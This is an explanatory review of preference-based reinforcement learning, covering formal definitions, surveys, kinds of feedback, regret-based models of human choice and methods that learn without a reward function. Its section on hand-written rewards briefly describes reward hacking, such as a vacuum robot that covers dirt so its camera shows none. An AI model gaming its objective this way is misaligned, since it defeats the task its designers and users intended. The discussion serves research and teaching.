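# Preference-based reinforcement learning: its methods, and whether they make behaviour easier to explain

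## What preference-based reinforcement learning is and what is claimed for it

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Most of it depends on a numerical score for the agent's behaviour, and somebody has to write the rule that produces the score. In preference-based methods, a teacher, usually a person, instead compares two examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from a collection of these choices. Researchers have applied the idea to robots, board games and text summarisation. A close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has played a large part in shaping how large language models behave.

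The usual argument for preference-based reinforcement learning is that comparing behaviours is easier than scoring them. Sometimes this comes with a second idea, that behaviour driven by expressed preferences is also easier to explain than behaviour driven by numerical rewards. The second idea sounds plausible, but it can mean several things, and few researchers have asserted it outright.

### A robot, a room and a reward

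A robot has to cross a room from the door to a charging dock while a person stands in the middle. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which consists of its own position, the person's position and how fast each is moving. The robot picks an *action*, such as a step forward or to the left, and a new state follows, partly by chance because the person may move. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, such as stepping left, or it may choose between actions with set probabilities, such as stepping left seven times in ten. The full sequence of states and actions in one crossing is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*.

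Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number for each step. The designer of this robot might write: plus 10 for reaching the dock, minus 1 for every second on the way, minus 50 for touching the person. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h).$$

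Training is then a search for the policy with the highest expected return. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, starting conditions, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

With the numbers above and no discounting, a twelve-second dash that narrowly misses the person earns 10 − 12 = −2. An arc that gives the person more room but takes twenty seconds earns 10 − 20 = −10, so the robot learns to dash. The designer can add a penalty for closeness but has to decide how large to make it. If it is too small, the robot still dashes, and if it is too large, the robot creeps along the walls. The preference-based approach starts from difficulties like this with hand-written rewards. Most people who watched both crossings could immediately say which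 they preferred, but not by how many points.

### Replacing the reward with comparisons

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, put this on a formal footing. They begin with a Markov decision process that has no reward, a construction they take from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, and add a source of comparisons. The result is a *Markov decision process with preferences*, a list of six items:

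$$(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho).$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $\delta(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sixth item, $\rho$, replaces the reward. For trajectories $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, $\rho(\tau_i \succ \tau_j)$ is the probability that the teacher prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$. It is a probability because teachers make mistakes and contradict themselves. The agent never observes $\rho$ directly, only a finite set $\zeta$ of comparisons such as "the arc over the dash".

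The definition of preferences over trajectories also covers preferences between single actions, since comparing two actions in the same state amounts to comparing two trajectories that are one step long. A common simplification is to assume that one of the two options is always preferred, so that $\rho(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = 1 - \rho(\tau_j \succ \tau_i)$. This excludes cases where a teacher cannot rank two crossings because one is quicker and the other safer. When some pairs are incomparable in this way, the preferences form only a partial order, and there may be no single best policy.

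What should the agent do with $\zeta$? A policy $\pi$ makes some trajectories likelier than others. The probability of a given trajectory is the chance of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the world responds as it did:

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Wirth and colleagues count a preference $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ as satisfied when $\Pr_\pi(\tau_1) > \Pr_\pi(\tau_2)$. Since a hair's-breadth margin would meet that condition, they ask for the widest margin available:

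$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \left( \Pr{}_\pi(\tau_1) - \Pr{}_\pi(\tau_2) \right).$$

Suppose the person stands still, every move has a certain result, and the robot's only choice is at the door, where it takes the arc with probability 0.7 and the dash with probability 0.3. The difference is 0.4. Training pushes it towards 1, where the robot always takes the arc. With many comparisons, each contributes a loss (the negative of its difference), and the agent minimises a weighted sum of the losses. Comparisons can conflict, so satisfying one may mean satisfying another less. The agent could in principle give more weight to comparisons that involve danger, though Wirth and colleagues found that all the methods then available weighted every comparison equally.

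This objective does not record why the arc was better. The formula is the same whether the reason was the distance from the person, the lower speed, or the smoothness of the turn.

Comparisons can also express preferences that rewards cannot. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, point out that any reward function can be converted into preferences by taking the difference between the rewards for two state-action pairs as the strength of preference between them. Preferences cannot always be converted back into rewards. Their example is a teacher who judges a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose option A ranks first, second and third on those features, option B third, first and second, and option C second, third and first. Then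 B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. No assignment of one number to each option can reproduce this cycle. A group vote can also produce a cycle, even when every member's preferences are consistent. Explaining an agent's behaviour by a score it maximises therefore requires assuming that the underlying preferences contain no cycles, or that removing them does no harm.

### Acting, comparing, updating

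The robot first makes several crossings under its current policy. The algorithm selects two of them and shows the pair, called a *query*, to the teacher, who picks one. The algorithm adds the answer to $\zeta$ and computes a new policy from all the answers so far, and the process repeats with new crossings. The algorithm can also learn in a single pass from stored crossings and answers, without a teacher present. In the interactive version, the choice of pairs matters a lot, because the teacher gives feedback only on those pairs.

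Wirth and colleagues distinguish three things that the updating step can learn.

The most direct approach is to learn a *policy* from the comparisons, without an intermediate model. The algorithm adjusts the policy, or a collection of candidate policies, until it tends to produce the crossings the teacher liked.

An algorithm can instead learn a *model of the preferences themselves*, which takes a state and two actions and estimates which action the teacher would prefer. For example, if a robot beside the table has four possible moves, the model compares every pair of moves. Each comparison counts as a vote for one move, and the robot makes the move with the most votes.

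The remaining option is a *utility function*, which assigns a number $U(s,a)$ to each state and action. The algorithm fits the numbers so that their sum over the preferred trajectory exceeds their sum over the rejected one, then passes them to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards. Wirth and colleagues use the word "utility" because the fitted numbers need not match whatever the teacher has in mind. They only need to lead to the same best policy, and they may change as new comparisons arrive.

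Most current work takes this last course, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025). That complicates any contrast between "preferences" and "numerical rewards". Although their numbers come from different sources, a robot with a fitted utility and a robot with a hand-written reward both maximise a sum of numbers, step by step, in the same way.

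The teacher does not have to be a person. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) defines the field simply as learning a reward from preference labels. Its labels come from a vision-language model, a program that takes in images and text, applied to scenes of a simulated robot arm. It would be false to say that such an arm behaves as it does because people preferred it.

### The surveys and their scope

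Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently in 2011, one led by Riad Akrour and the other by Weiwei Cheng. In their preliminary survey of 2013, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz complained that researchers still shared no definition of a preference and no consensus on what to assume about the underlying decision process. They proposed defining a preference as a relation between two sequences of states and actions, and identified the hard step as getting from preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies. The obvious rule, that one policy beats another if every trajectory it can produce is better, is nearly useless when policies are random, because no policy can beat another if they all have some chance of taking every action. Wirth and Fürnkranz divided the existing ways around this problem into value-based methods,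 which assigned each policy a number and were already more common, and relational methods, which compared policies without assigning numbers.

The 2017 survey, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, grew out of that paper. It supplied the formal definition given above, which allows for a teacher who makes mistakes, and replaced the two families with the three objects of learning. It also set out the choices a designer of such a system has to make: what kind of comparison to ask for, what to learn from it, how to decide which steps of a trajectory led to the preference, how to pick new queries, and how to optimise the policy.

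*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) keeps the definition and extends the framework to cover later work. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown that a deep neural network could serve as the utility function, which allowed the method to be used on simulated robots and Atari games. Other researchers had proved bounds on how fast certain algorithms learn, built a benchmark with simulated teachers, and used human comparisons to train systems to summarise text.

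Kaufmann and colleagues first released their survey in 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They present it as the continuation of the 2017 survey and concentrate on later work. They focus on methods that learn a reward model (their name for the utility function) and then train a policy on it, which is a narrower range of methods, but they cover more kinds of feedback under the term *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The term began as another name for learning from relative judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues use it to cover preference-based learning, which relies on comparisons and rankings, as well as learning from numerical ratings, corrections, advice on which action to take, remarks in ordinary language and signals that people give unintentionally.

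Researchers use the term "preference-based" inconsistently. Christiano and colleagues called their work preference-based, yet others routinely cite it as a founding paper of RLHF. Some authors reserve the term for methods that learn a policy directly, without a utility function. The 2017 survey uses it more broadly, to cover all three objects of learning.

### What "easier to explain" could mean

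The surveys recommend preferences for reasons other than making behaviour easier to explain. Wirth and colleagues argue that preferences are easier to specify because a teacher who compares options does not have to invent numbers, balance objectives in advance or know much about reinforcement learning, so more people can use the technique for more tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues also hope that feedback will match what people want more closely than a hand-written reward does. Colaço Carr and colleagues say that preferences are often more natural to specify and can express goals that rewards cannot. Abdelkareem and colleagues do discuss explanations, but they suggest that teachers might give them to the agent along with their preferences, to help it learn.

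Preference-based reinforcement learning may make it easier to specify what an agent should do, but whether it also makes the agent's behaviour easier to explain depends on what needs explaining and to whom. The two claims are easy to confuse because we would expect anything a person can easily express to be easy to explain back to them.

One meaning is that **the agent's objective is easier to read**. A comparison concerns behaviour that anyone can watch, whereas "minus 50" means little until one knows what else earns or loses points. But a few hundred comparisons are only evidence about an objective, and somebody still has to work out what the objective is. Wirth and colleagues themselves describe a reward function as a compact definition of the task. Unlike a neural network fitted to comparisons, the three numbers for the robot in the room fit on one line, and a reader can see immediately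 that none of them is for keeping a distance.

Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, make this complaint about earlier methods. They argue that it is hard to measure how well the learned function matches the teacher's true evaluation, because that evaluation is not available as a formula. Someone has to judge the match by studying the function and its effect on the agent. Bewley and Lecue regard this as largely a problem of interpretability, and deep networks are notoriously hard to study in this way, so they constrain the learned function to be a decision tree. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, do the same with preferences over simulated fast-jet flights, and obtain scores that come with a rationale. The rationale comes from the tree, and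 a designer could write a reward by hand in the same form, so this work is better evidence that readable models make behaviour easier to explain than that preferences do.

Another meaning is that **single decisions are easier to justify**. Suppose a person in the room asks why the robot turned left at the table. "Because you preferred crossings that kept clear of people" sounds more like a reason than "because left had the higher expected return". But the teacher compared whole crossings and may not have considered the table at all. Working out which steps caused the preference is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the algorithm has to make assumptions to solve it. Having the teacher compare actions in a single state avoids the problem, and "you told me that left beats right here" would be a real justification. However, Wirth and colleagues note that such comparisons require a teacher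 who can foresee the long-term outcome of each action, and a robot in a busy room will mostly be in states that nobody has compared.

Knowing an agent's training objective is also not enough to explain its decisions, whatever kind of feedback the objective came from. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) observe in *BXRL* that agents often learn undesired behaviours that seem to defy their rewards. If this can happen with a reward that the designer wrote and can read, it can also happen with a utility fitted to comparisons. *BXRL* treats explaining an action, a trajectory and a whole policy as separate queries, and adds a fourth for patterns of action that recur across many episodes.

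The last meaning is that **people understand the agent better**, in that they can tell why it moved as it did and what it will do next. Of these meanings, this is the one researchers have come closest to asserting. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that a robot that takes account of a user's preferences while it learns will be more transparent than one that does not. They build on earlier work in persuasive technology and online marketing, which suggested that personalising a system might make it more transparent. Their experiment only partly supported the hypothesis. A web notice of the study's 2025 journal version has a bolder heading, *On the explainability of Deep RL and its improvement* through human preferences.

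That study uses "preference" in its everyday sense. Each participant picked one of four navigation styles, such as passing obstacles clockwise, and a supervising mechanism steered the robot towards that style where the robot's own estimates allowed. The robot learned from numerical rewards throughout, and nobody compared two trajectories, so even a clear success would have been little evidence about learning from comparisons. Success might also have come simply from participants seeing the behaviour they had asked for and therefore not being surprised by it. A designer could get the same effect by writing a reward for going clockwise. Someone who had not been asked for a preference would not have the same advantage in understanding the robot.

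## Choosing the feedback: rewards, ratings or comparisons

Before training starts, the designer of the robot in the room has to choose what kind of feedback people will give. They can write a reward function, rate crossings on a scale, or pick the better of two crossings. The choice affects how the work is divided between the teacher and the algorithm, and what record is available later to explain the robot's behaviour.

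### Four problems with hand-written rewards

Wirth and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty of writing rewards to four problems: reward hacking, reward shaping, infinite penalties and unknown trade-offs. They argue that designers who use preferences don't have to choose arbitrary reward values, shape rewards or fix trade-offs in advance, but they don't list avoiding reward hacking among the benefits.

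In *reward hacking*, an agent collects the reward without doing the task. A robotic vacuum cleaner that earns a reward when its camera shows no dirt may learn to cover the dirt up. Comparisons help here because a teacher who sees the robot do this will prefer a run in which it cleans. But a teacher who sees only the robot's camera feed can't tell covered dirt from a clean floor either. Even a teacher with a better view judges only the runs that the algorithm shows. A utility fitted to those judgements is an estimate, and an agent that maximises it may find behaviour that nobody has compared and whose utility is overestimated.

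*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot learning to walk. Early in training, the robot mostly falls over. If the teacher makes only the obvious comparisons, preferring standing to lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. The teacher also needs to make less obvious comparisons, such as preferring crawling forward to lying still.

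A written reward can fail in the same way. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked the language model GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated two-legged walker. The formula gave up to 1 point for speed, 0.5 for an upright posture and 0.5 for height, so a walker that stood still at the right height got half the maximum. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so the same walker gets one sixth of the maximum.

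The two faults look alike but are found in different ways. Cao and colleagues could find theirs by reading a few lines of code. In the example from Kompatscher and colleagues, every answer is correct, since standing is better than lying down. The fault comes from the comparisons that nobody made, so the teacher would probably notice it only by watching the robot stand still. But the teacher can then correct it without changing any code, by preferring the next clip in which the robot moves forward.

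*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for useful steps on the way to a goal. If the robot in the room earns points only at the dock, and never reaches the dock by chance, it has nothing to learn from. The designer can add points for getting closer, but if there are too many, the robot may earn more by hovering near the dock than by docking. Wirth and colleagues report that performance can be very sensitive to the values chosen. A teacher can give the same guidance without numbers, by preferring the failed crossing that got nearer. This leaves the designer with less tuning, but the teacher has to judge new attempts at every stage of the robot's progress. Kompatscher and colleagues report that teaching a simulated robot to walk forward by standard pairwise comparison takes over 700 comparisons.

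Some outcomes call for an infinite penalty. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a cancer treatment, where the algorithm should avoid the patient's death above all else. A reward of minus infinity would express this, but standard algorithms cannot work with it. If every treatment carries some risk of death, every treatment has an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm cannot choose between them. The designer therefore picks a finite number, which sets how much risk of death a smaller tumour can justify.

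A doctor who compares treatment histories can prefer every history in which the patient lives to every one in which the patient dies. But if the algorithm then fits a finite utility to these answers, death again gets a finite value, which this time nobody has chosen deliberately. The answers may also offer little guidance on what that value should be, because always preferring survival to death doesn't settle whether an extra 1 per cent risk of death is acceptable for a better chance of remission.

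Comparisons help most when the right trade-off is unknown. A designer who does not know how to weigh time against distance from the person would otherwise have to try several weights and watch the results. With comparisons, a teacher might choose the twenty-second arc over the twelve-second dash. From many such choices, an algorithm can estimate how much extra time a given gain in distance is worth. The pairs have to trade time against distance, because an algorithm can't learn the trade-off from a pair in which one crossing is both quicker and safer.

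Even an informative set of choices is harder to interpret than a written penalty. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, Lambert adds that a preference model at best compresses many things people care about into a single number.

### When a number is the better choice

Comparisons make little sense where a program can check success. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. A program can easily mark millions of answers to the first kind of question as right or wrong, and anyone can understand the reason "it was correct". The same is true of winning a game. Wirth and colleagues point out that a numerical reward also transfers more easily. The rule "plus 10 for reaching the dock" applies in any room that has a dock, while a set of comparisons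 concerns crossings of one particular room.

In 2025, rewards computed by fixed rules became a standard way to improve language models at mathematics and programming. For its R1 model, released that January, the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, and reward models fitted to preferences to score answers to open-ended requests.

Researchers who study learning from human judgements also still usually measure their results against numerical rewards. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ran most of their experiments with simulated teachers, whose answers came from the simulator's own reward. They cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of their proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

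An automatic check usually gives one number at the end of a trajectory, without showing which steps contributed to it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from only the total reward can take far more attempts than learning from a reward at each step. In their two-step example, the agent already knows how the world responds to its actions, and the reward depends on $d$ features. Existing algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return after roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if the agent receives a reward at each step, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$ if it receives only the total.

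This is a worst case. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total scores when the problem meets certain conditions, and they prove that it stays about as efficient when extended to comparisons between trajectories. By their account, the large loss of efficiency can come from judging trajectories as wholes, and replacing the total score with a comparison adds comparatively little to that loss.

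A designer can also combine the two. Cao and colleagues start from a rough reward $r^0$, which may be a designer's best guess, and use comparisons to train a correction $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The tests used simulated robot arms that had to unlock a door or press a button, and a program acted as the teacher. Robots trained on the rough rewards alone succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time, and the correction raised this to 100 per cent.

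Half of such a robot's objective is a formula that people can read, but reading only that half can mislead them about the robot's goal. Cao and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the rough reward, so that it favoured moving away from the button. The correction overrode it, and the robot still reached 100 per cent.

### What the teacher compares

A designer who chooses comparisons must also decide what the teacher will compare. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences over actions, states and trajectories. The more of an option's consequences the teacher sees, the less they have to predict.

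For an *action preference*, the teacher compares two actions in the same state, such as stepping left or right at the table. The teacher may mean that left is better at this moment or that left leads to a better crossing overall. The first kind of judgement is easier to make but hard to combine across states. Suppose the teacher prefers left at the door because it gives the person more room, but that step leads into a narrow gap where every move comes too close to the person. The teacher can say which move in the gap is less bad. But these comparisons can't show whether the extra room at the door was worth ending up in the gap, because each applies within one state. Rewards would show this, because they can be added across states.

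Judgements about the whole future do not have this problem. The algorithm only has to pick the preferred action in each state and generalise to states that nobody has judged. But the teacher has to know how things will turn out. Wirth and colleagues describe a way to make this easier, which Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues introduced in 2012. The algorithm tries each action and then follows a policy it already has, so the teacher can look at actual continuations instead of imagining the best possible one.

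A *state preference* compares two situations, such as standing beside the table and standing in the gap. Formally, it means that some action in the better state is preferable to every action in the worse one. State preferences can therefore compare different parts of the room, which action preferences cannot. If the judgements concern the long term, the robot can head for the most preferred state within reach, provided it knows which actions lead where. Short-term judgements are again not enough, because they do not determine whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than several visits to a fairly good one. The teacher no longer has to compare actions but still has to estimate what will follow from each state.

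*Trajectory preferences* are the least demanding for the teacher, who sees how each attempt ended and can also notice things like a jerky movement. But the algorithm has to work out which steps made the difference, which is called the credit assignment problem. This is harder when the two trajectories start in different places, since the teacher may have preferred one crossing only because it began closer to the dock. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs.

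Many current systems instead use *segments*, which are short clips of an attempt. In most of the experiments by Cao and colleagues, attempts lasted 500 steps and the teacher compared 50-step clips. A clip is quicker to judge than a full attempt, and it narrows down the steps that could have caused the preference. But it usually ends before the outcome is known, so the teacher has to predict what comes next, much as when comparing states.

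### Preferring the segment with the lower return

Algorithms that learn from segments usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose the robot in the room walks towards the dock for two seconds in one clip and away from it for two seconds in another. With a reward of −1 per second, both clips have a return of −2, so the assumption implies that a teacher has no reason to prefer either, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

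An alternative is to assume that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the actions in a segment fell short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \right].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return the robot can achieve from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest it can achieve if it takes action $a$ first. For each second the robot walks away, it loses 1 point immediately and another walking back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues for regret with an example that uses the same numbers.

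The two measures can also rank a pair of segments in opposite orders. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a car travelling at high speed near a brick wall. One segment ends just before the car hits the wall, so it includes no crash penalty. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape and loses some reward. The first segment has the higher return, but according to the paper, most readers would probably prefer the second.

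*SP3O* (2026) falls between the two. It assumes that a teacher considers what would happen after the clip ends, but judges this by how the agent in the clip is behaving, without needing to know what perfect behaviour is.

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers judge pairs of animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with each clip's return shown above it as a guide for close cases. They report that in comparisons like the one they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They give no count, so this is weak evidence of how often it happens.

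Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the exact reward in a delivery game, in which a vehicle moves around a grid, and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Without further prompting, people's answers fitted regret fairly well. In one experiment, a group was trained to judge routes by return, yet its answers matched return less closely than the untrained group's answers matched regret. Both groups knew the reward, so ignorance of it cannot explain the difference.

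These experiments mainly tested whether an interface can change the preferences people express. In the largest, with 124 participants, one group saw the return of each route, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but in both groups that saw one, preferences shifted towards that measure. Training people to calculate one of the measures also shifted their preferences towards it, with ten people per group. In a follow-up experiment, people trained in the delivery game and then compared routes in a different game. Only the training in return had a clear effect on their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired participants out.

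The wording of the question also had a small effect. Three groups of nine people each answered a different version. Answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" fitted return slightly but significantly better than answers to "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change how closely the answers fitted regret.

These results also matter for explanation, because "You preferred this route" is only part of the reason if a different question or a number on the screen would have changed the answer. They make the remark by Cao and colleagues more interesting too, since a displayed return should have pushed their volunteers towards the higher-scoring clip. Kompatscher and colleagues did not display predicted rewards, to avoid this influence.

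### What rankings and ratings add

A teacher can rank more than two crossings. A ranking of $n$ crossings yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking four gives the algorithm six comparisons.

Ratings can also be converted into comparisons, because any crossing rated "good" beats any crossing rated "bad". But Wirth and colleagues note that an algorithm cannot recover ratings from comparisons alone. If two crossings are both terrible, a teacher who compares them can only pick one or call them equal, while a teacher who rates them can say that both are bad. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can supply this extra information reliably.

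How much of it reaches the robot depends on the algorithm. The method in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assigns each grade a band of returns and fits a utility that places each trajectory in the right band. Kharyal and colleagues propose a method that needs no bands. It takes one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by their predicted returns and compares these ranks with the grades. If three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference:

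$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Training adjusts the utility to reduce this loss. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method accepts exactly those utilities that put every higher-rated trajectory above every lower-rated one. This condition concerns only order, so the method uses ratings as an efficient source of comparisons. If two crossings are both rated terrible, it uses that information only to place them below the better ones.

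In the human study, eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips from one or both of two simulated tasks, a robot arm reaching for a target and a one-legged robot hopping. Participants chose how many grades to use and used between 4 and 12, with some putting only one clip in a grade. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Despite this variation, robots trained with the new method learned faster and achieved higher returns than robots trained with the 2023 method on the same ratings.

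The participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that rating clips is not hard. None of them compared clips, so we can't tell from this study whether rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues tested their method against comparison-based ones only in simulation, where it reached higher final returns in four of six tasks. They gave each method the same number of answers, although a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison and only one to give a rating.

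The 2023 study asked people to give both kinds of feedback. Participants answered the same questions about each, including how hard they had worked and how stressed they had felt, and then said which was more mentally demanding. According to Kharyal and colleagues' summary, people found ratings less effortful and felt more successful with them.

People's standards change as they watch a robot learn, a problem for ratings that comparisons mostly avoid. A crossing that looks good in the first hour may look mediocre once the robot has improved. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this in their simulations by dividing poor attempts into several grades early on and merging those grades later. For explanation, a rating has the advantage of making sense without a second crossing to compare. But it means little without its scale, since a 3 may be the second-highest of five grades for one person and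 the fourth-lowest of twelve for another.

### Comparing groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more information from each comparison by letting people judge groups of clips. Their interface arranges clips by similarity of behaviour in a branching diagram, and the teacher selects two groups and chooses the better one. The program then converts that choice into pairs of clips, one from each group. For groups of five and eight clips, it draws eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Using all forty possible pairs often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

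Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried this interface and an ordinary pairwise one, in varying order, for 21 minutes each. They had to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move right, with height as the tie-breaker. The group interface produced 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time. This figure counts pairs that the program derived, so people did not necessarily make 86.7 per cent more decisions. The error rate was 10.8 per cent with groups and 12.8 per cent with pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference, and with ten participants it could easily be chance. The trained robots scored 1,043 on average with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers do not claim that this difference is statistically significant.

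Their main result, a 69.34 per cent improvement in final returns, comes from simulated teachers. The simulated teacher that explored the diagram chose groups by their true returns, which a person cannot do. When every method had to use the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairwise comparison shrank and was no longer significant.

Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and more useful than the pairwise one, but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot did so with the group interface, but described the pairwise one as quick and "less cognitively demanding".

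The error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Kompatscher and colleagues told participants what to prefer and counted an answer as wrong when it disagreed with the simulator's reward. This is reasonable for a task with a stated goal, but by the same measure the volunteers who disliked a clumsy, high-scoring movement of the robot arm would have been wrong.

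## Learning a policy or a ranking of actions without a reward function

An algorithm has to turn the teacher's comparisons of crossings into behaviour. Most current systems fit a utility function and then maximise it, but several methods don't fit one. The older ones search for a policy that agrees with the comparisons, or learn which of two actions is better. Two newer ones, direct preference optimisation and contrastive preference learning, rearrange the usual equations to eliminate the reward. Several of these methods still assume that the teacher has a numerical score in mind, although they all appear to rely on preferences alone.

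### Searching for the policy the teacher has in mind

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) have a teacher compare two short clips that start in the same state. They assume that the teacher has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. For each candidate policy, the algorithm calculates how probable the teacher's answer would be if that candidate were the target.

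This requires a measure of how much two clips differ. Wilson and colleagues add up the distances between the states and between the actions at each step:

$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_t \left( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \right).$$

Let $d(\tau, \theta)$ be the average distance between a clip $\tau$ and the clips that a policy with parameters $\theta$ would produce from the same start. If $\theta$ is the target, the chance that the teacher prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

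$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{d(\tau_2, \theta) - d(\tau_1, \theta)}{\sigma} \right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a larger $\sigma$ allows for more mistakes. Bayes' rule then combines the answers into a probability for each policy, called the posterior.

Suppose the robot in the room has only two candidate policies, always arcing and always dashing, and both are equally likely at first. The teacher prefers a clip of an arc to a clip of a dash. The arc clip is 1 unit from what the arcing policy would do and the dash clip is 3 units from it. For the dashing policy, these distances are swapped. With $\sigma = 1$, the teacher's answer has a probability of $\Phi(2)$, about 0.977, under the arcing policy and 0.023 under the dashing policy. The arcing policy therefore has a posterior probability of 0.977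 after this answer. Real policies have continuous parameters, so Wilson and colleagues draw many samples from the posterior and keep the most probable one.

The distance function is the weak point. Wirth and colleagues note that straight-line distances are hard to use when states have many dimensions, and that a sensible distance may be hard to define at all when states are not continuous. Distance can mislead even in a simple room, where an arc to the left of the person and an arc to the right may be equally good even though they are far apart. According to the model, a teacher whose target is the left-hand arc should prefer a dash down the middle to the right-hand arc, because the dash is closer to the target.

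The algorithm also needs a simulator to generate each candidate's clips. The experiments used four simulated problems, including riding a bicycle, and a program replaced the teacher. The program had access to a hand-designed target policy and compared clips using the distance function that the algorithm assumed. The experiments therefore test whether the method can recover a policy when its assumptions hold, but not whether people judge clips this way.

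For a given target, these formulas score every clip by its distance from the target's behaviour, even though they contain no reward. The teacher prefers the clip with the lower score, apart from mistakes. This rules out a teacher whose preferences form a cycle.

### Ranking whole policies by their wins

A simpler approach is to run two policies, show the teacher a trajectory from each, and count the wins. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) do this in *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm*. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and estimates the chance that one beats another from $N$ pairs of trajectories:

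$$\Pr(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\tau_i^{\pi_1} \succ \tau_i^{\pi_2}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the first trajectory wins and 0 otherwise. If the teacher finds two trajectories equal or cannot rank them, each policy gets half a win. A procedure called racing chooses which comparisons to make until it can identify the best candidates with high probability. The algorithm then creates new candidates from the best ones and starts again.

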